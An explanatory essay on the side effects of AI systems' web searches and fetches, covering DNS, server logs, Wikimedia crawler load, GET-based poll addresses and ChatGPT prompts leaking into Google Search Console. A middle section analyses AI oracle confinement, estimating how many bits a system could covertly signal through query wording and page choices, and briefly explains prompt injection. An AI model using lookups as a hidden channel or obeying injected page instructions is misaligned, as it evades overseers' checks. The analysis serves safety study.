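# How read-only web lookups change the world, and which of their effects offline copies remove

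## What happens when a system looks something up on the web

A single web lookup can be a query (the words sent to a search engine), a fetch (a request for the page at one address, or URL), or both in turn. Engineers usually call a program's access read-only if it can search and fetch but cannot post, buy or send mail. Many AI systems have this kind of access.

"Read-only" describes the program's side of the exchange. Other people's machines receive the queries and page requests, log and count them, and sometimes do further work in response. Most of these effects are tiny, such as one more line in a log or one more visit in a monthly total. They start to matter when lookups arrive in great numbers, when a query discloses something private, or when the recipient is hostile. Engineers reduce them by answering from stored copies of pages, searching a fixed, offline copy of the web, or passing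 queries through an intermediary that hides the sender.

### From the query to the response

Suppose someone asks an AI system about the side effects of a medicine, and the system starts by sending a search query. The search operator, meaning whoever runs the search engine or its index, receives the text of the query, the time and the IP address of the machine that sent it. If the system runs in a data centre, that address usually belongs to the company behind the system, not to the person who asked. But the operator still receives any name or diagnosis included in the query. It can store the query, add it to its statistics and use it to choose advertisements.

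The search returns a list of titles, short extracts and addresses. Sometimes an extract already contains the answer, so the system opens none of the sites and their owners don't learn of the lookup. Otherwise the system picks an address to open. If the links on the results page go through the search operator's server, the operator also learns which one the system picked.

Before the page can open, the system's machine has to use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn the site's name into an IP address. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) describes the steps for a name such as www.example.com. The machine sends a query to a recursive resolver, a server that finds the address for it. The resolver may belong to the internet provider, an employer's network or a public service such as Google Public DNS. If the resolver has nothing useful in memory, it queries a root name server, which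 refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which hold the address. In the basic procedure, the resolver sends the whole query at each stage, so the root servers receive the full name although they need only its last part. A later refinement sends each server only what it needs.

Who learns of the visit depends on what the resolver has stored. It keeps answers for a while, so the servers further up receive only the queries it cannot answer itself, and they usually see the resolver's IP address instead of the user's. The resolver's operator sees nearly everything and can record it or refuse to answer. An eavesdropper between the user's machine and the resolver can see almost as much, because almost all of this traffic was still unencrypted in 2021, according to Wicinski. Wicinski illustrates the harm with the website of Alcoholics Anonymous, which is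 public, although the fact that a given person visits it should not be. By sending the right sort of query, an outsider can sometimes find out whether the resolver still has an answer stored, and so whether one of its clients recently looked up that name.

Next the machine connects to the origin server, which is run by or for the site owner and holds the original page. On an encrypted connection, a network operator along the route cannot read the page or the full URL. It can normally read the site's name, though, because the client's opening message carries the name unencrypted under TLS 1.3, a current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, describes this field as "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted" and specifies a way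 to encrypt the opening message. The publication notice, the RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), is dated 4 March 2026. Even with the opening message encrypted, an unencrypted DNS question or the server's IP address can still reveal the site, according to a pre-publication copy of the document (Rescorla, 2025).

The client then fetches the page, normally with GET, the request method that asks a server for the current version of a page. The request carries the rest of the URL and some headers, including the user-agent string, a label the program sends to identify itself, such as Claude-User. When a search form uses GET, the client puts the words from the form in the URL. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard for the protocol that carries web pages, warns that sensitive data may end up there.

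A server may have to do work to produce the response. A URL looks like a file path and sometimes is one, but Fielding notes that a server may instead run a program with the request as its input and return the output. After responding, most servers add a line to an access log. O'Reilly, a publisher of technical handbooks, lists the usual fields: the method, the URL, the protocol versions, a status code, the sizes of the messages, the time, the user-agent string and the "Referer" header, which gives the address of the page that led to this one. A site owner can use the log to work out which pages are popular and which programs visit, and then block a program, buy more capacity or write more on a subject in demand. A hostile owner can prepare a different page for the next visit.

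A cache, a store of earlier responses, can cut the sequence short. If the cache holds a copy of the page (a cache hit), it answers from that copy, and the origin server has no record that anyone read the page. If it has no copy (a cache miss), many caches fetch the live page and keep it, and the origin server logs an ordinary visit. O'Reilly describes how some publishers respond to the gaps in their logs by making their most important pages uncacheable, a practice known as cache busting, so that every request has to reach them. Popular pages produce most of the hits, while an odd address that nobody has requested before produces a miss, so caching conceals least when a request is most revealing. Whoever runs the cache can also record both hits and misses.

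### A plain fetch and a full browser

A program that needs only the words on a page can stop when the response arrives. By then it has sent one DNS query and one GET request, and the site's owner has one log line recording it.

After receiving the file, a full browser also requests the images, style sheets and scripts listed in it, many of them on other companies' servers, without any involvement of the user. Wicinski calls a DNS request primary if it is for the name that the user typed or clicked, secondary if the browser adds it because of embedded content, and tertiary if the DNS service makes it for its own purposes, such as finding the address of a name server. A single page can involve dozens of domain names. For each one it contacts, the browser may need another DNS request, another connection and another GET request, and another firm logs the visit.

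Scripts also report things that a server log cannot record. The IETF's *Web analytics* lists the data that its own site collects with a program called Matomo, including clicks on links to outside sites and the time pages take to download, along with the browser's language and user-agent string. A click on an outside link sends a request to the outside site, so the IETF's server would have no record of it unless something in the page reported it. At the IETF, only the people who run the system may see the raw records, while staff, some contractors and its steering group get summaries. On other sites, the reports may go to an advertising company that collects them from many sites.

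Some browsers also look up the domain names in links before anyone clicks them, to save time if someone does. Wicinski adds that reading an HTML page stored on one's own disk can trigger DNS requests, so a saved page is not offline if a full browser opens it on a connected machine.

Replacing the browser with a plain text fetch is an easy way to cut the number of recipients from dozens to a few. The search operator and the resolver still receive their queries, and the site still logs the request. A plain text fetch also fails on pages that need a script to display their text, which is one reason designers still give AI systems browsers.

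### What "safe" means in the HTTP standard

The usual technical basis for calling web lookups read-only is the definition of a safe method in section 9.2.1 of the HTTP standard, RFC 9110. A method is safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that a client using it neither requests nor expects any change on the origin server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden on that server. The standard lists GET, HEAD (which requests only a page's headers), OPTIONS and TRACE as safe.

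Fielding says the definition does not stop a server from doing things that are harmful or not read-only when it receives a safe request. The request still counts as safe because the client did not ask for those things and is not accountable for them. For example, most servers append each request to an access log, which is considered safe even though the log might eventually fill the storage and crash the server. Selecting an advertisement on the web is also a safe request, although it will often charge an advertising account. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, likewise says that servers can log safe requests or keep statistics on them, because the client requested no change.

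The definition is meant to let search engine crawlers follow every link they find, and browsers fetch pages in advance, without risking damage with each GET. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs a deletion, the standard requires the site owner to disable that action for safe methods. Not all owners have done so. In 2005, Google Web Accelerator, which fetched links before the user clicked them, triggered deletions on sites that had left such actions enabled.

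Calling a method "safe" therefore establishes what the client asked for and who is responsible for any other effects. It doesn't establish whether anything changed, or limit what a request may carry. For example, the IETF has drafted a method called QUERY, which would count as safe even though the client sends content to the server in the request body.

This division of responsibility makes sense for designers of browsers and crawlers, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know, or limit, what an AI system causes. For example, a program might select an advertisement in order to charge the advertiser. Its request uses GET, which is a safe method whatever the sender's purpose. The standard refers to reasonable use, which arguably excludes running up a stranger's bill, but a server cannot check this because the request has the same form either way.

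### Three kinds of effect

A lookup gives information to others, which is an effect even if nothing further happens. The search operator gets the words of the query, the DNS resolver's operator gets the site's name, and the site owner gets the URL and the time. Whether this matters depends on who they are and what the words reveal.

Other effects are changes in a count or a price. A page's visit count rises by one, or an advertiser's balance falls. These changes happen even if no person reads the individual request, and they add up as requests are repeated. Fielding states that ten identical GET requests may have the same intended effect as one, but the server is still free to log each of them separately.

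The remaining effects are things a machine does in response to a request. The server runs a program to build the page, the resolver sends its own queries to other name servers, and the badly built site deletes a record. These effects can extend well beyond the machine that received the request.

One fetch can have all three kinds of effect at once. They are worth separating because a remedy for one may not change another. For example, a proxy that hides the sender's IP address changes what the site owner learns about the sender, but the page's view count still goes up by one and the server still has to handle the request.

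Effects of all these kinds also differ in whether the system chose them. An AI system typically chooses its queries, which results to open, and the order and number of its requests. It does not choose the images that a browser loads, the further queries that the resolver sends or the line added to the log. One request can have both chosen and unchosen effects, as in the advertising example, where a system may choose to follow a link without knowing that doing so costs somebody money. Unchosen effects can be harmful in bulk, but the system cannot steer them unless it knows about them. Once it knows about an effect, it can use that effect as a means to an end.

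Some requests fall between the system's own choices and background activity, because the system sends them but somebody else picked them. A prompt injection is text in a page or file that an AI system reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. If a page contains an instruction to open a certain address and the system obeys, the system composed the fetch, but the effect is the one the page's author wanted. Counting the fetch as the system's own choice would blame the wrong party, but counting it as background would be worse, since somebody designed it to have its effect.

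### Lookups as output

These distinctions matter most for a system meant only to answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They consider using Oracle AI to control systems far more capable than people, and find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

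One difficulty is that even a perfectly confined oracle with a single output channel affects the world through what it tells people, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. In their deliberately pessimistic model, the oracle picks one output from a set, at least one output in the set would eventually lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle would pick that output. Their low-bandwidth oracle avoids this problem because it can give only answers from a list drawn up by its designers, none of which could lead to release. The designers might do this by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle can answer only yes or no.

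The argument works only if the list covers everything that leaves the system. A lookup counts as output because the system composes the query and a company elsewhere receives it, before the person who asked has seen any answer. If the list restricts only the final answer and the system may search freely on the way, a wider channel stays open.

The other design in the same paper, the counterfactual oracle, has a similar problem. With some small probability, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the reward is zero. The oracle thus has nothing to gain from influencing readers, since it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. But if it can use a search engine, it has readers in every case, because hiding the answer does not hide the queries it sent.

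As part of their business, search operators and site owners act on the queries and visits they receive, which is enough reason to count lookups as affecting the world. This reasoning doesn't depend on an AI system using a search log to persuade someone to help it escape. That is far-fetched for present systems, since a search engine returns a list of pages and nobody at the company is waiting for a message from an AI system.

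A system could put information into its lookups by choosing among them. A free choice among N options can carry up to log2 N bits, where log2 N is the number of times you must double 1 to reach N. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 options at most 10. The bits from successive free choices add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn about splitting a long message into short ones. Suppose designers trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might get the first 5 bits from one oracle and the last 5 from another. If they cannot check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles can each deliver part of a dangerous message, although each part is harmless alone. A search session has the same structure, because queries follow one another and usually nobody checks them in between.

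The figure is the most the system can signal through its choice. The system can reach it only if it is free to pick any of the options and the recipient can tell them apart and knows what each stands for. The figure excludes anything else the lookup reveals. If the system must copy the user's question word for word into the search box, N is 1 and the system's choice carries 0 bits, but the search operator still receives the entire question.

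Suppose someone asks a system which of Jupiter's four largest moons has the greatest mass, and it must reply A, B, C or D. That reply carries at most 2 bits. To find the answer, the system sends three queries, each of which could be worded in 64 ways that a reviewer would pass without a second look. The figure of 64 is invented but reasonable, since four words can be arranged in 24 orders, which makes word order alone worth about 4.6 bits. Each query then carries up to 6 bits, and the three together carry up to 18, enough for 262,144 distinguishable sequences, compared with four possible answers. If the system also opens one of ten results after each query, each choice adds up to 3.3 bits, or about 10 bits in total.

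The search operator receives the 18 bits. The 10 or so bits go to the site owners, who each see only the visits to their own pages. The person who asked reads 2 of the total of about 30 bits, and may be the only one checking the system's output.

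## Site logs, server load and page counts: the case of Wikipedia

The most ordinary trace of a lookup is one more line in the access log of the site that the system opened. Suppose a clinic emails its patients a newsletter, and a patient pastes a link from it into Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and asks about the side effects of lithium. Claude fetches the page, and the clinic's server adds a line such as this invented one:

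```
203.0.113.7 - - [14/Sep/2026:09:12:41 +0000] "GET /lithium/side-effects?reader=4471 HTTP/1.1" 200 18432 "-" "Claude-User"
```

The line is in the Combined Log Format, a common layout that *Log Files*, in the Apache web server's manual, explains field by field. The request came from the network address 203.0.113.7. The first hyphen after the address stands in for an identity check that hardly anyone uses, and the second for a username, which the server would have only if the page required a login. The square brackets hold the date and time. The request follows, with the method (GET), the path and parameters of the URL, and the protocol version. The owner knows the site's name, so the path and parameters give them the full URL. The status code 200 means that the server delivered the page, and 18432 is the size of the response in bytes. The next field is for the address of the referring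 page, and its hyphen means that the client did not report one. The line ends with the user-agent string, which is often longer in practice.

The parameter "reader=4471" may identify the patient, even though the network address is not the patient's. If the clinic put a different number in each patient's copy of the newsletter, it can tell from this line which patient probably asked an AI system about lithium, and when.

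Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that website publishers may retain any parameters passed in the URL when its web fetch tool requests a page. This applies even though the basic version of the tool is eligible for "zero data retention", an arrangement meant to keep customers' data from being stored at Anthropic. OpenAI's security post *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) also notes that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. A website can therefore still have a record of a request after the AI company has deleted every copy it holds.

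The owner can't trust everything in the line, though, because the client supplies the referring page and the user-agent string and can put anything in them. According to Apache's documentation, malicious clients can even insert control characters into a log.

### What the user-agent string discloses

AI companies label their web requests by purpose. OpenAI lists GPTBot, which collects pages that may go into training; OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results; OAI-AdsBot, which checks pages submitted as advertisements; and ChatGPT-User, which may visit a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Anthropic similarly uses ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' questions.

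When ChatGPT-User or Claude-User appears in a site's log, somebody has probably just asked an AI system something to which the page looked relevant. Sometimes the label also includes the name of the program used. ai.rud.is' *Site Observatory* (2026), a small technology blog's analysis of its own log, lists visits from Claude-User with "claude-code" and a version number added. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, so the person behind such a visit is probably writing software.

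The label is easy to fake. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other firms' websites, notes in its documentation that any client can send any user-agent string. It recommends that sites instead check the cryptographic signatures on requests from its own browser service. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses its programs use, so a site owner can check whether a supposed ChatGPT-User visit came from one of them.

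An AI system can also visit a site without identifying itself. Some browsing agents operate an ordinary browser, and *FP-Agent* (2026) tested how well sites can recognise seven of them. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one, while the paper's own method caught all seven, mainly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, because the technical details of their browsers did little to distinguish one agent from another. Site owners learn less about who is asking from a lookup through such a browser, but they are also more likely to count it as a human visit.

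### What a series of lines discloses

Many log lines together show what kind of program is visiting, even without the label. The ai.rud.is analysis of November 2026 covers 620,363 requests since March. An AI model wrote the analysis, so its guesses about visitors' motives deserve some caution, but the counts come from the server's log.

| Label | Purpose | Requests | Network addresses | Requests per address |
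|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | training | 5,048 | 217 | 23 |
| GPTBot | training | 2,051 | 112 | 18 |
| Claude-User | users' questions | 3,069 | 1,538 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-User | users' questions | 4,639 | 2,009 | 2 |

The training crawlers send many requests from each address, while the programs that answer questions send about two. ChatGPT-User made more than twice as many requests as GPTBot but opened only 326 different pages, compared with GPTBot's 623, presumably because people's questions keep leading to the same popular posts. Timing also helps distinguish programs from readers. One address requested 3,225 different URLs within four seconds, which no reader could do. According to the analysis, these requests came from a program working through a word list.

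Spreading requests over so many addresses makes it harder to connect the lookups behind a single question, but not impossible. If the clinic's low-traffic website receives three Claude-User requests within a minute, for its pages on lithium, lithium with ibuprofen, and lithium in pregnancy, the owner can guess that they belong together and roughly what the person wanted to know. On a busy site, the three requests would be hard to pick out among thousands of others.

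Some lookups never reach the owner's log. *Bot traffic hitting my blog* reports that most of the blog's traffic stops at a content delivery network, a set of caches run by another company, so the blogger counts readers with a script in the page that reports to his server. Many site owners now rely on such scripts. *Access logging in 2025* (2025), by another blogger, calls server logs mostly useless for studying human visitors, because bots make up most of the traffic and some of them claim to be browsers.

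Script-based counters have the opposite weakness. They miss most crawlers, which request the raw page and never run the script, according to *AI agent traffic*, documentation from Tinylytics, a company that sells visitor statistics. A lookup that fetches plain text therefore usually adds only to the server log, while one that uses a full browser also runs the script and may be counted as a person.

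### Crawler load on Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has published unusually detailed figures on the load that automated visits place on its systems. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download multimedia files had grown by 50% since January 2024. The post attributed this largely to programs that scrape images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of 144 million freely licensed files. *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides the Foundation presented to an IETF meeting, gives the 50% as a rise in bandwidth generally, but the original post supports the figure only for multimedia downloads.

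This extra traffic leaves less room for surges of human interest. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article got more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, which doubled network traffic. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues argue that the Foundation could normally have absorbed this surge, but that the steady rise in scraping had reduced its spare capacity.

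The cost of serving a page depends heavily on how popular it is. Wikimedia stores copies of recently requested articles in regional data centres, close to its readers. If the regional centre has no copy, the request goes on to a core data centre, which costs Wikimedia much more. People tend to want the same articles at the same time, but crawlers read in bulk, including pages that hardly anyone visits, so more of their requests reach the core data centres.

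Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of the requests that reach its core data centres, which take the most resources to serve. If the two shares count comparable requests, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the core (65/35 divided by 35/65). The Wikimedia Foundation's engineers started looking into this during a systems migration, when they noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the core came from clients that ran JavaScript as a browser would.

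When *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, republished the post, a member of its team who writes as HaeB objected that the scrapers alone were not to blame, because the Foundation had offered no public bulk copy of the Commons files for over a decade. It had long told people who wanted Wikipedia's text to download a bulk copy, but people who wanted the images couldn't do that. Mueller replied that companies also scrape material that the Foundation does offer in bulk or through its paid service, probably because they prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points seem right, and hers matters for any plan to replace live lookups with stored copies, because offering a copy does not stop people from fetching the live page.

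These figures mainly measure the collection of training data, not the load AI systems put on Wikimedia by answering questions. But a question about an obscure village or a minor composer leads to the same resource-intensive kind of request. In *New global API rate limits*, Tweed (2026) announced on 2 March that the Foundation would limit how fast programs may send requests to its data interfaces, because automated traffic was still causing an unsustainable load.

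### Bots that Wikimedia had counted as people

Automated visits also distort the count of readers. In October 2025 Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation announced that some visits the foundation had counted as human came from bots. heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*, a German news report on his post, says that page views rose markedly in May and that new methods of analysis then exposed bots built to evade Wikimedia's detection. After the correction, human page views were roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

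Before the correction, anyone watching the totals could have mistaken a decline in interest for growth. The Foundation needs the right figure because its volunteers come from among its readers. Outside researchers use the counts too. Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, used them to report that people had viewed Wikipedia articles 1.9 trillion times in a decade, or about 508 million times a day. Pew counts bots separately and attributes more than 88 billion views in 2025 to them. At 508 million a day, people would make about 185 billion views in a year, so bots' share of all views would be roughly a third, close to the Foundation's figure of 35%.

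This separation depends on recognising the bots. An AI system that labels its fetches is counted as automated and does little harm to the statistics. One that uses an ordinary browser may be counted as human, even if nobody meant to deceive. A single miscounted view is too small to notice in Wikipedia's total, but Wikimedia also publishes counts for individual articles. If an article had four readers a day and an AI system counted as human opened it three times in one day, its readership would appear to have risen by 75%.

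### How site owners respond

A site owner's mildest response to unwanted visits is a rule in robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that programs should avoid. The file works only if programs obey it. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* found that about 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers. Anthropic states that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, obey the file and that owners can also ask them to slow down. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user starts the visit. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation included ChatGPT-User among the programs covered by robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

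A site owner who doesn't want to rely on crawlers' cooperation can block requests from certain network addresses. Anthropic advises against this because a blocked bot can't read the site's robots.txt file. Wikimedia's engineers do block crawlers that threaten to slow the site down for readers. The Wikimedia Foundation's rules also ask programs to download media over no more than two connections at once and at no more than 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. The Foundation refers some heavier users to Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid service.

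Other owners welcome AI visitors. The blog ai.rud.is offers each post in Markdown, a plain text format that programs can read more easily than a full web page, and these copies had received 11,342 requests by November 2026. The Markdown copy of its log analysis opens with a notice inviting AI agents to introduce themselves on a shared page elsewhere. The blog also keeps decoys for intruders. A program that tries to open a file where careless owners keep passwords receives a fake file, and the owner learns what the program was looking for. A hostile site can use the same method to show an AI agent a page that human visitors never see.

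### An address that counts votes

Fetching some addresses records more than a visit. *Yes, You Can Track AI Search Engines in Google Search Console!* (Yesilyurt, 2025) is a blog post by Metehan Yesilyurt, who writes about search engines. It is about finding AI systems' queries in the reports that Google gives site owners, and it ends with a list of poll addresses for AI agents. The polls are about the post itself, such as how useful it was and whether the agent would cite it. Each answer has its own address, and fetching that address casts the vote. The agent can add its model's name and the type of task to the address. The site counts one vote per poll and page each day, and a later vote replaces the earlier one.

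A separate set of URLs accepts feedback, including a message of up to 1,000 characters and the topic of the user's question. The site asks agents to leave out personal details, but the URL format doesn't stop them from including any.

All this happens through GET, a request method that Fielding's HTTP standard classes as safe. A program that is only allowed to read can therefore vote, and a careless one might do so by opening every link on the page. Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a page it has fetched, so Claude cannot use it to send its own message through a feedback address. But it can open the ready-made poll addresses, because they are printed on the page.

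Site owners have long known about the problem. Palmer (2003) described an online poll for the Weblog Awards that also counted votes by GET. Somebody had placed an image tag with the voting address on several major sites, so visitors' browsers tried to load the "image" and voted without the visitors' knowledge.

### One lookup and many

A single lookup is enough to cast a vote on Yesilyurt's blog or to leave a patient's number in a clinic's log, and the site's owner may keep the record for years. One request for a rarely read Wikipedia article also changes which pages the regional data centre stores, so the next reader nearby gets the article faster.

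A single lookup puts almost no load on a site. Apache estimates that access logs grow by a megabyte or more per 10,000 requests, or at least 100 bytes each. The server behind ai.rud.is typically answers in under 5 milliseconds, and all the AI crawlers together downloaded less than a gigabyte from it in eight months. It took an enormous number of requests to use up Wikimedia's spare capacity, and no single request would have justified a rate limit.

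The measures that owners then take affect light and heavy users alike. If a site blocks Claude-User because of too many visits, it also blocks the person who wanted to ask about a single page.

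## Search queries shown to site owners: the case of Google Search Console

A site's server log records only the people and programs that open its pages. Google also uses a free tool, Google Search Console, to tell site owners about searches in which their pages appeared in the results, even if nobody opened them. If an AI system searches Google and reads the extracts without opening any results, the sites' logs don't record the search, but the owners may still be able to read the query.

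### What a site owner can see

Google's *Performance report (Search results)*, the help page for the tool's main report, lists four measures. Impressions are the number of times the site appeared in search results, and clicks are the number of times someone followed a link from those results to the site. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. Average position is the rank of the site's highest result, with 1 at the top of the page, averaged over the searches in which the site appeared. The owner can export these figures and group them by query, page, country, device or date.

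Suppose the clinic with the page on lithium finds this row in its report: "lithium with ibuprofen", 40 impressions, 2 clicks, average position 6.3. The clinic learns that people or programs searched for those words and that at least 38 of the 40 searches brought it no visitor. The row contains no name or network address, so the clinic can't tell who was searching unless the query itself identifies them.

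According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, Google generally counts an impression for every result on the page it delivers, including those the user never scrolls to. An impression therefore doesn't mean that anybody read the link. Google doesn't count results that the user would have to click to reach, such as those on the next page.

Google also hides the text of rare queries. Google's *A deep dive into Search Console performance data filtering and limits* (2022) defines these "anonymized queries" as ones that no more than a few dozen users issued over two to three months. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, calculated that anonymized queries accounted for 46.77% of websites' search traffic in April 2025.

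A small test suggests that the filter removes unusual questions. *GSC's Huge Search Gap*, from ZipTie.dev, reports that its author asked Google the same question about the company's website for several days, from different devices and accounts, and the question never appeared in Search Console. Google's rule would produce the same result, since one person with a few accounts falls well short of a few dozen users. The author instead concluded that Google wasn't ready to report conversational searches.

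### ChatGPT prompts in strangers' reports

From September 2025, some long personal messages reached site owners, which that rule should have prevented. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* (Belanger, 2025), an article on the technology news site Ars Technica, describes queries, sometimes longer than 300 characters, that looked like messages to a chatbot. Jason Packer, owner of the analytics firm Quantable, was among the first to draw attention to them, in a blog post that October. He reviewed 200 on a single site. In one, a user asked whether a boy who teased her had feelings for her. Another seemed to come from an office manager and included business information for a planned announcement about returning to the office. Only the users' side of the conversations appeared.

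Packer investigated with web consultant Slobodan Manić and, according to the technology news site TechSpot, spent weeks reproducing the problem with different inputs. Manić noticed that every odd query began with the address of a page about ChatGPT on OpenAI's website. Google had apparently split this address into the words "openai", "index" and "chatgpt" and returned sites that ranked highly for them. The owners of those sites could then read the entire query, including the user's message.

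The people who received the messages therefore had no connection with what the messages were about. Some ran sites that had covered an earlier incident in which Google indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had marked as public. A question about a boy could appear in the Search Console report of someone who had written about ChatGPT and privacy.

Packer and Manić suspected a faulty prompt box on the OpenAI page, which added the page's address to whatever the user typed. The box also passed on a setting, "hints=search", that made ChatGPT search the web almost every time, when it would normally search only if it determined that it needed to. Belanger followed their instructions for finding such queries and confirmed that similar strings existed.

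From this, Packer and Manić inferred that OpenAI was scraping Google, meaning that software loaded Google's ordinary results pages and copied their contents. Packer argued that searches made through an API (a data connection for programs) or a private arrangement don't appear in Search Console, so somebody must have scraped the results of these searches, which did appear. They believed they might have "the first definitive proof" that OpenAI scraped Google with users' actual prompts.

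Others had already suspected that ChatGPT used Google's results. In July 2025 Solis (2025) tested ChatGPT with a newly published page and concluded in *Confirmed* that ChatGPT relied on the extracts in Google's results. The next month *The Information*, a technology news publication, cited unnamed sources who claimed that OpenAI was scraping Google to answer questions about current events.

OpenAI told Belanger that it knew of the issue and had resolved a glitch that "temporarily affected how a small number of search queries were routed". It declined to confirm Packer and Manić's theory, and Google declined to comment. ChatGPT users' messages almost certainly reached Google, because they appeared in Google's own tool and OpenAI acknowledged a routing fault. The scraping claim is less certain because it depends on Packer being right about which searches Search Console leaves out.

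Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many messages leaked. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and Packer feared that every prompt that led to a Google search was at risk. But a single faulty prompt box would also explain the evidence, and ChatGPT might normally write its own short queries and have sent whole prompts only by mistake. Manić asked whether messages typed on ChatGPT's main page were affected and got no answer. Packer also asked whether OpenAI had stopped scraping Google or had only stopped sending it raw prompts. He alleged that a separate company doing the scraping would have received the prompts too, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed either.

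It is also unclear how the messages got past Google's privacy filter. A few dozen people are very unlikely to have typed the same 300 characters. Software that repeated a search from many network addresses might look like many users, but this is a guess. People whose AI systems put private details into queries can't rely on the filter to keep those details from site owners.

Packer pointed out that the users had no reasonable way to prevent the leak, because none of them had clicked a button to share anything. The messages also seemed impossible to remove from Search Console. Some marketers saw them as useful data. An article in Search Engine Land, a trade publication, discussed the leaked searches as a possible way to learn what customers ask AI systems about a company.

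OpenAI's fix doesn't necessarily keep ChatGPT's own queries out of these reports. Practical Ecommerce's *Regex in GSC Reveals ChatGPT Searches* explains how site owners can look for them with a text filter. According to the article, ChatGPT and its browser, Atlas, increasingly search Google, and their queries tend to be longer than people's and are often about prices. People also search for prices, so the filter can only identify queries that are likely to be ChatGPT's.

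### Fragments of conversations with AI Mode

The report also includes messages that users send in AI Mode, Google's conversational AI search, which replies with text and links. In early August 2026, Anastasia Kourou, who manages search marketing at a Greek agency, found "yes", "yes go on" and "yes, pricing" in a list of queries. She asked John Mueller of Google about them on LinkedIn.

John Mueller replied that the performance report includes AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages. He linked to Google's help page on impressions. According to that page, a follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a new query, and Google attributes all impressions and clicks from the new response to that query. So if a user types "yes, pricing" and the response contains a link to a company's price list, the company may find "yes, pricing" among the queries in its report.

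Practical Ecommerce's *Filter AI Mode Prompts in Search Console* presents John Mueller's reply as confirmation that the odd queries were follow-up messages. His quoted words are more general, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Shows AI Mode Queries, Not In Generative AI Reports* (2026) more carefully says "We have to assume" that the queries came from AI Mode. That assumption is safe for bare replies such as "yes, pricing", because Google's documented rule implies that they would appear in Search Console, and few people would type them into an empty search box.

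The most detailed count, in Mohanadasan's *Yes, Go On* (2026), covers only his own website. He sorted sixteen months of queries by a fixed list of wording patterns and found 1,127 that seemed to come from conversations or software. These had 20,300 impressions in total, compared with millions of ordinary ones. The word "yes" alone had 110 impressions and 6 clicks at an average position of 4.5. A marketing blog could hardly rank that high for "yes" in ordinary results, but it could in an AI answer, where every link takes the position of the whole answer. Bare replies such as "yes" were absent from April to November 2025, first appeared in December, and have brought 20 to 30 impressions a month since March 2026.

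The evidence is weaker for longer queries. Mohanadasan classes 559 queries as conversational questions, with 8,834 impressions in total. One question about AI crawlers accounts for 2,998 of those impressions, about a third, and received no clicks. He argues that people almost never phrase a follow-up identically, so a program repeating a stored question seems a more likely source than thousands of conversations. Practical Ecommerce likewise warns that long queries with many impressions may come from software that monitors AI answers.

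The patterns can also match ordinary searches. Mohanadasan's *The AI Conversations Leaking Into Your Search Console* gives the example of "can you freeze cooked chicken", a normal search on a recipe site that looks like a question to a chatbot. His list covers only English, and he sells search-marketing tools, so his figures are best taken as evidence that such fragments exist, not as an estimate of how common they are. SALT.agency's *Google Search Console follow-up AI interactions in query reports* also found small numbers of them on its sites, with wide variation between sites.

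SALT.agency was surprised that Google's privacy filter let any messages to an AI system through, since they tend to be unique. It suggested that the filter might have separate rules for follow-ups. For a reply such as "yes", a simpler explanation is that Google hides queries based on how many users issue them, not how often one site appears for them, and far more than a few dozen people type "yes". Most of the unusual messages probably remain hidden. Over 59 days, 57.7% of the impressions on Mohanadasan's site had no query text. Google still counted them, so a search can change a site's totals even when the owner can't read the query.

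Some of the queries Mohanadasan found were instructions written for AI agents. One was to search for the current weather in Dubai and return the three most relevant results, and it included the words "do not invent results or urls". It ran about 2,160 times over five days in July 2026, roughly once every three minutes. Each time, Google's results included his article on how ChatGPT finds its sources, presumably because the instructions mentioned searching and sources. He doesn't know who ran it. Hiding the sender's address from Google would not have changed what he learned, because he read the instructions in the query itself.

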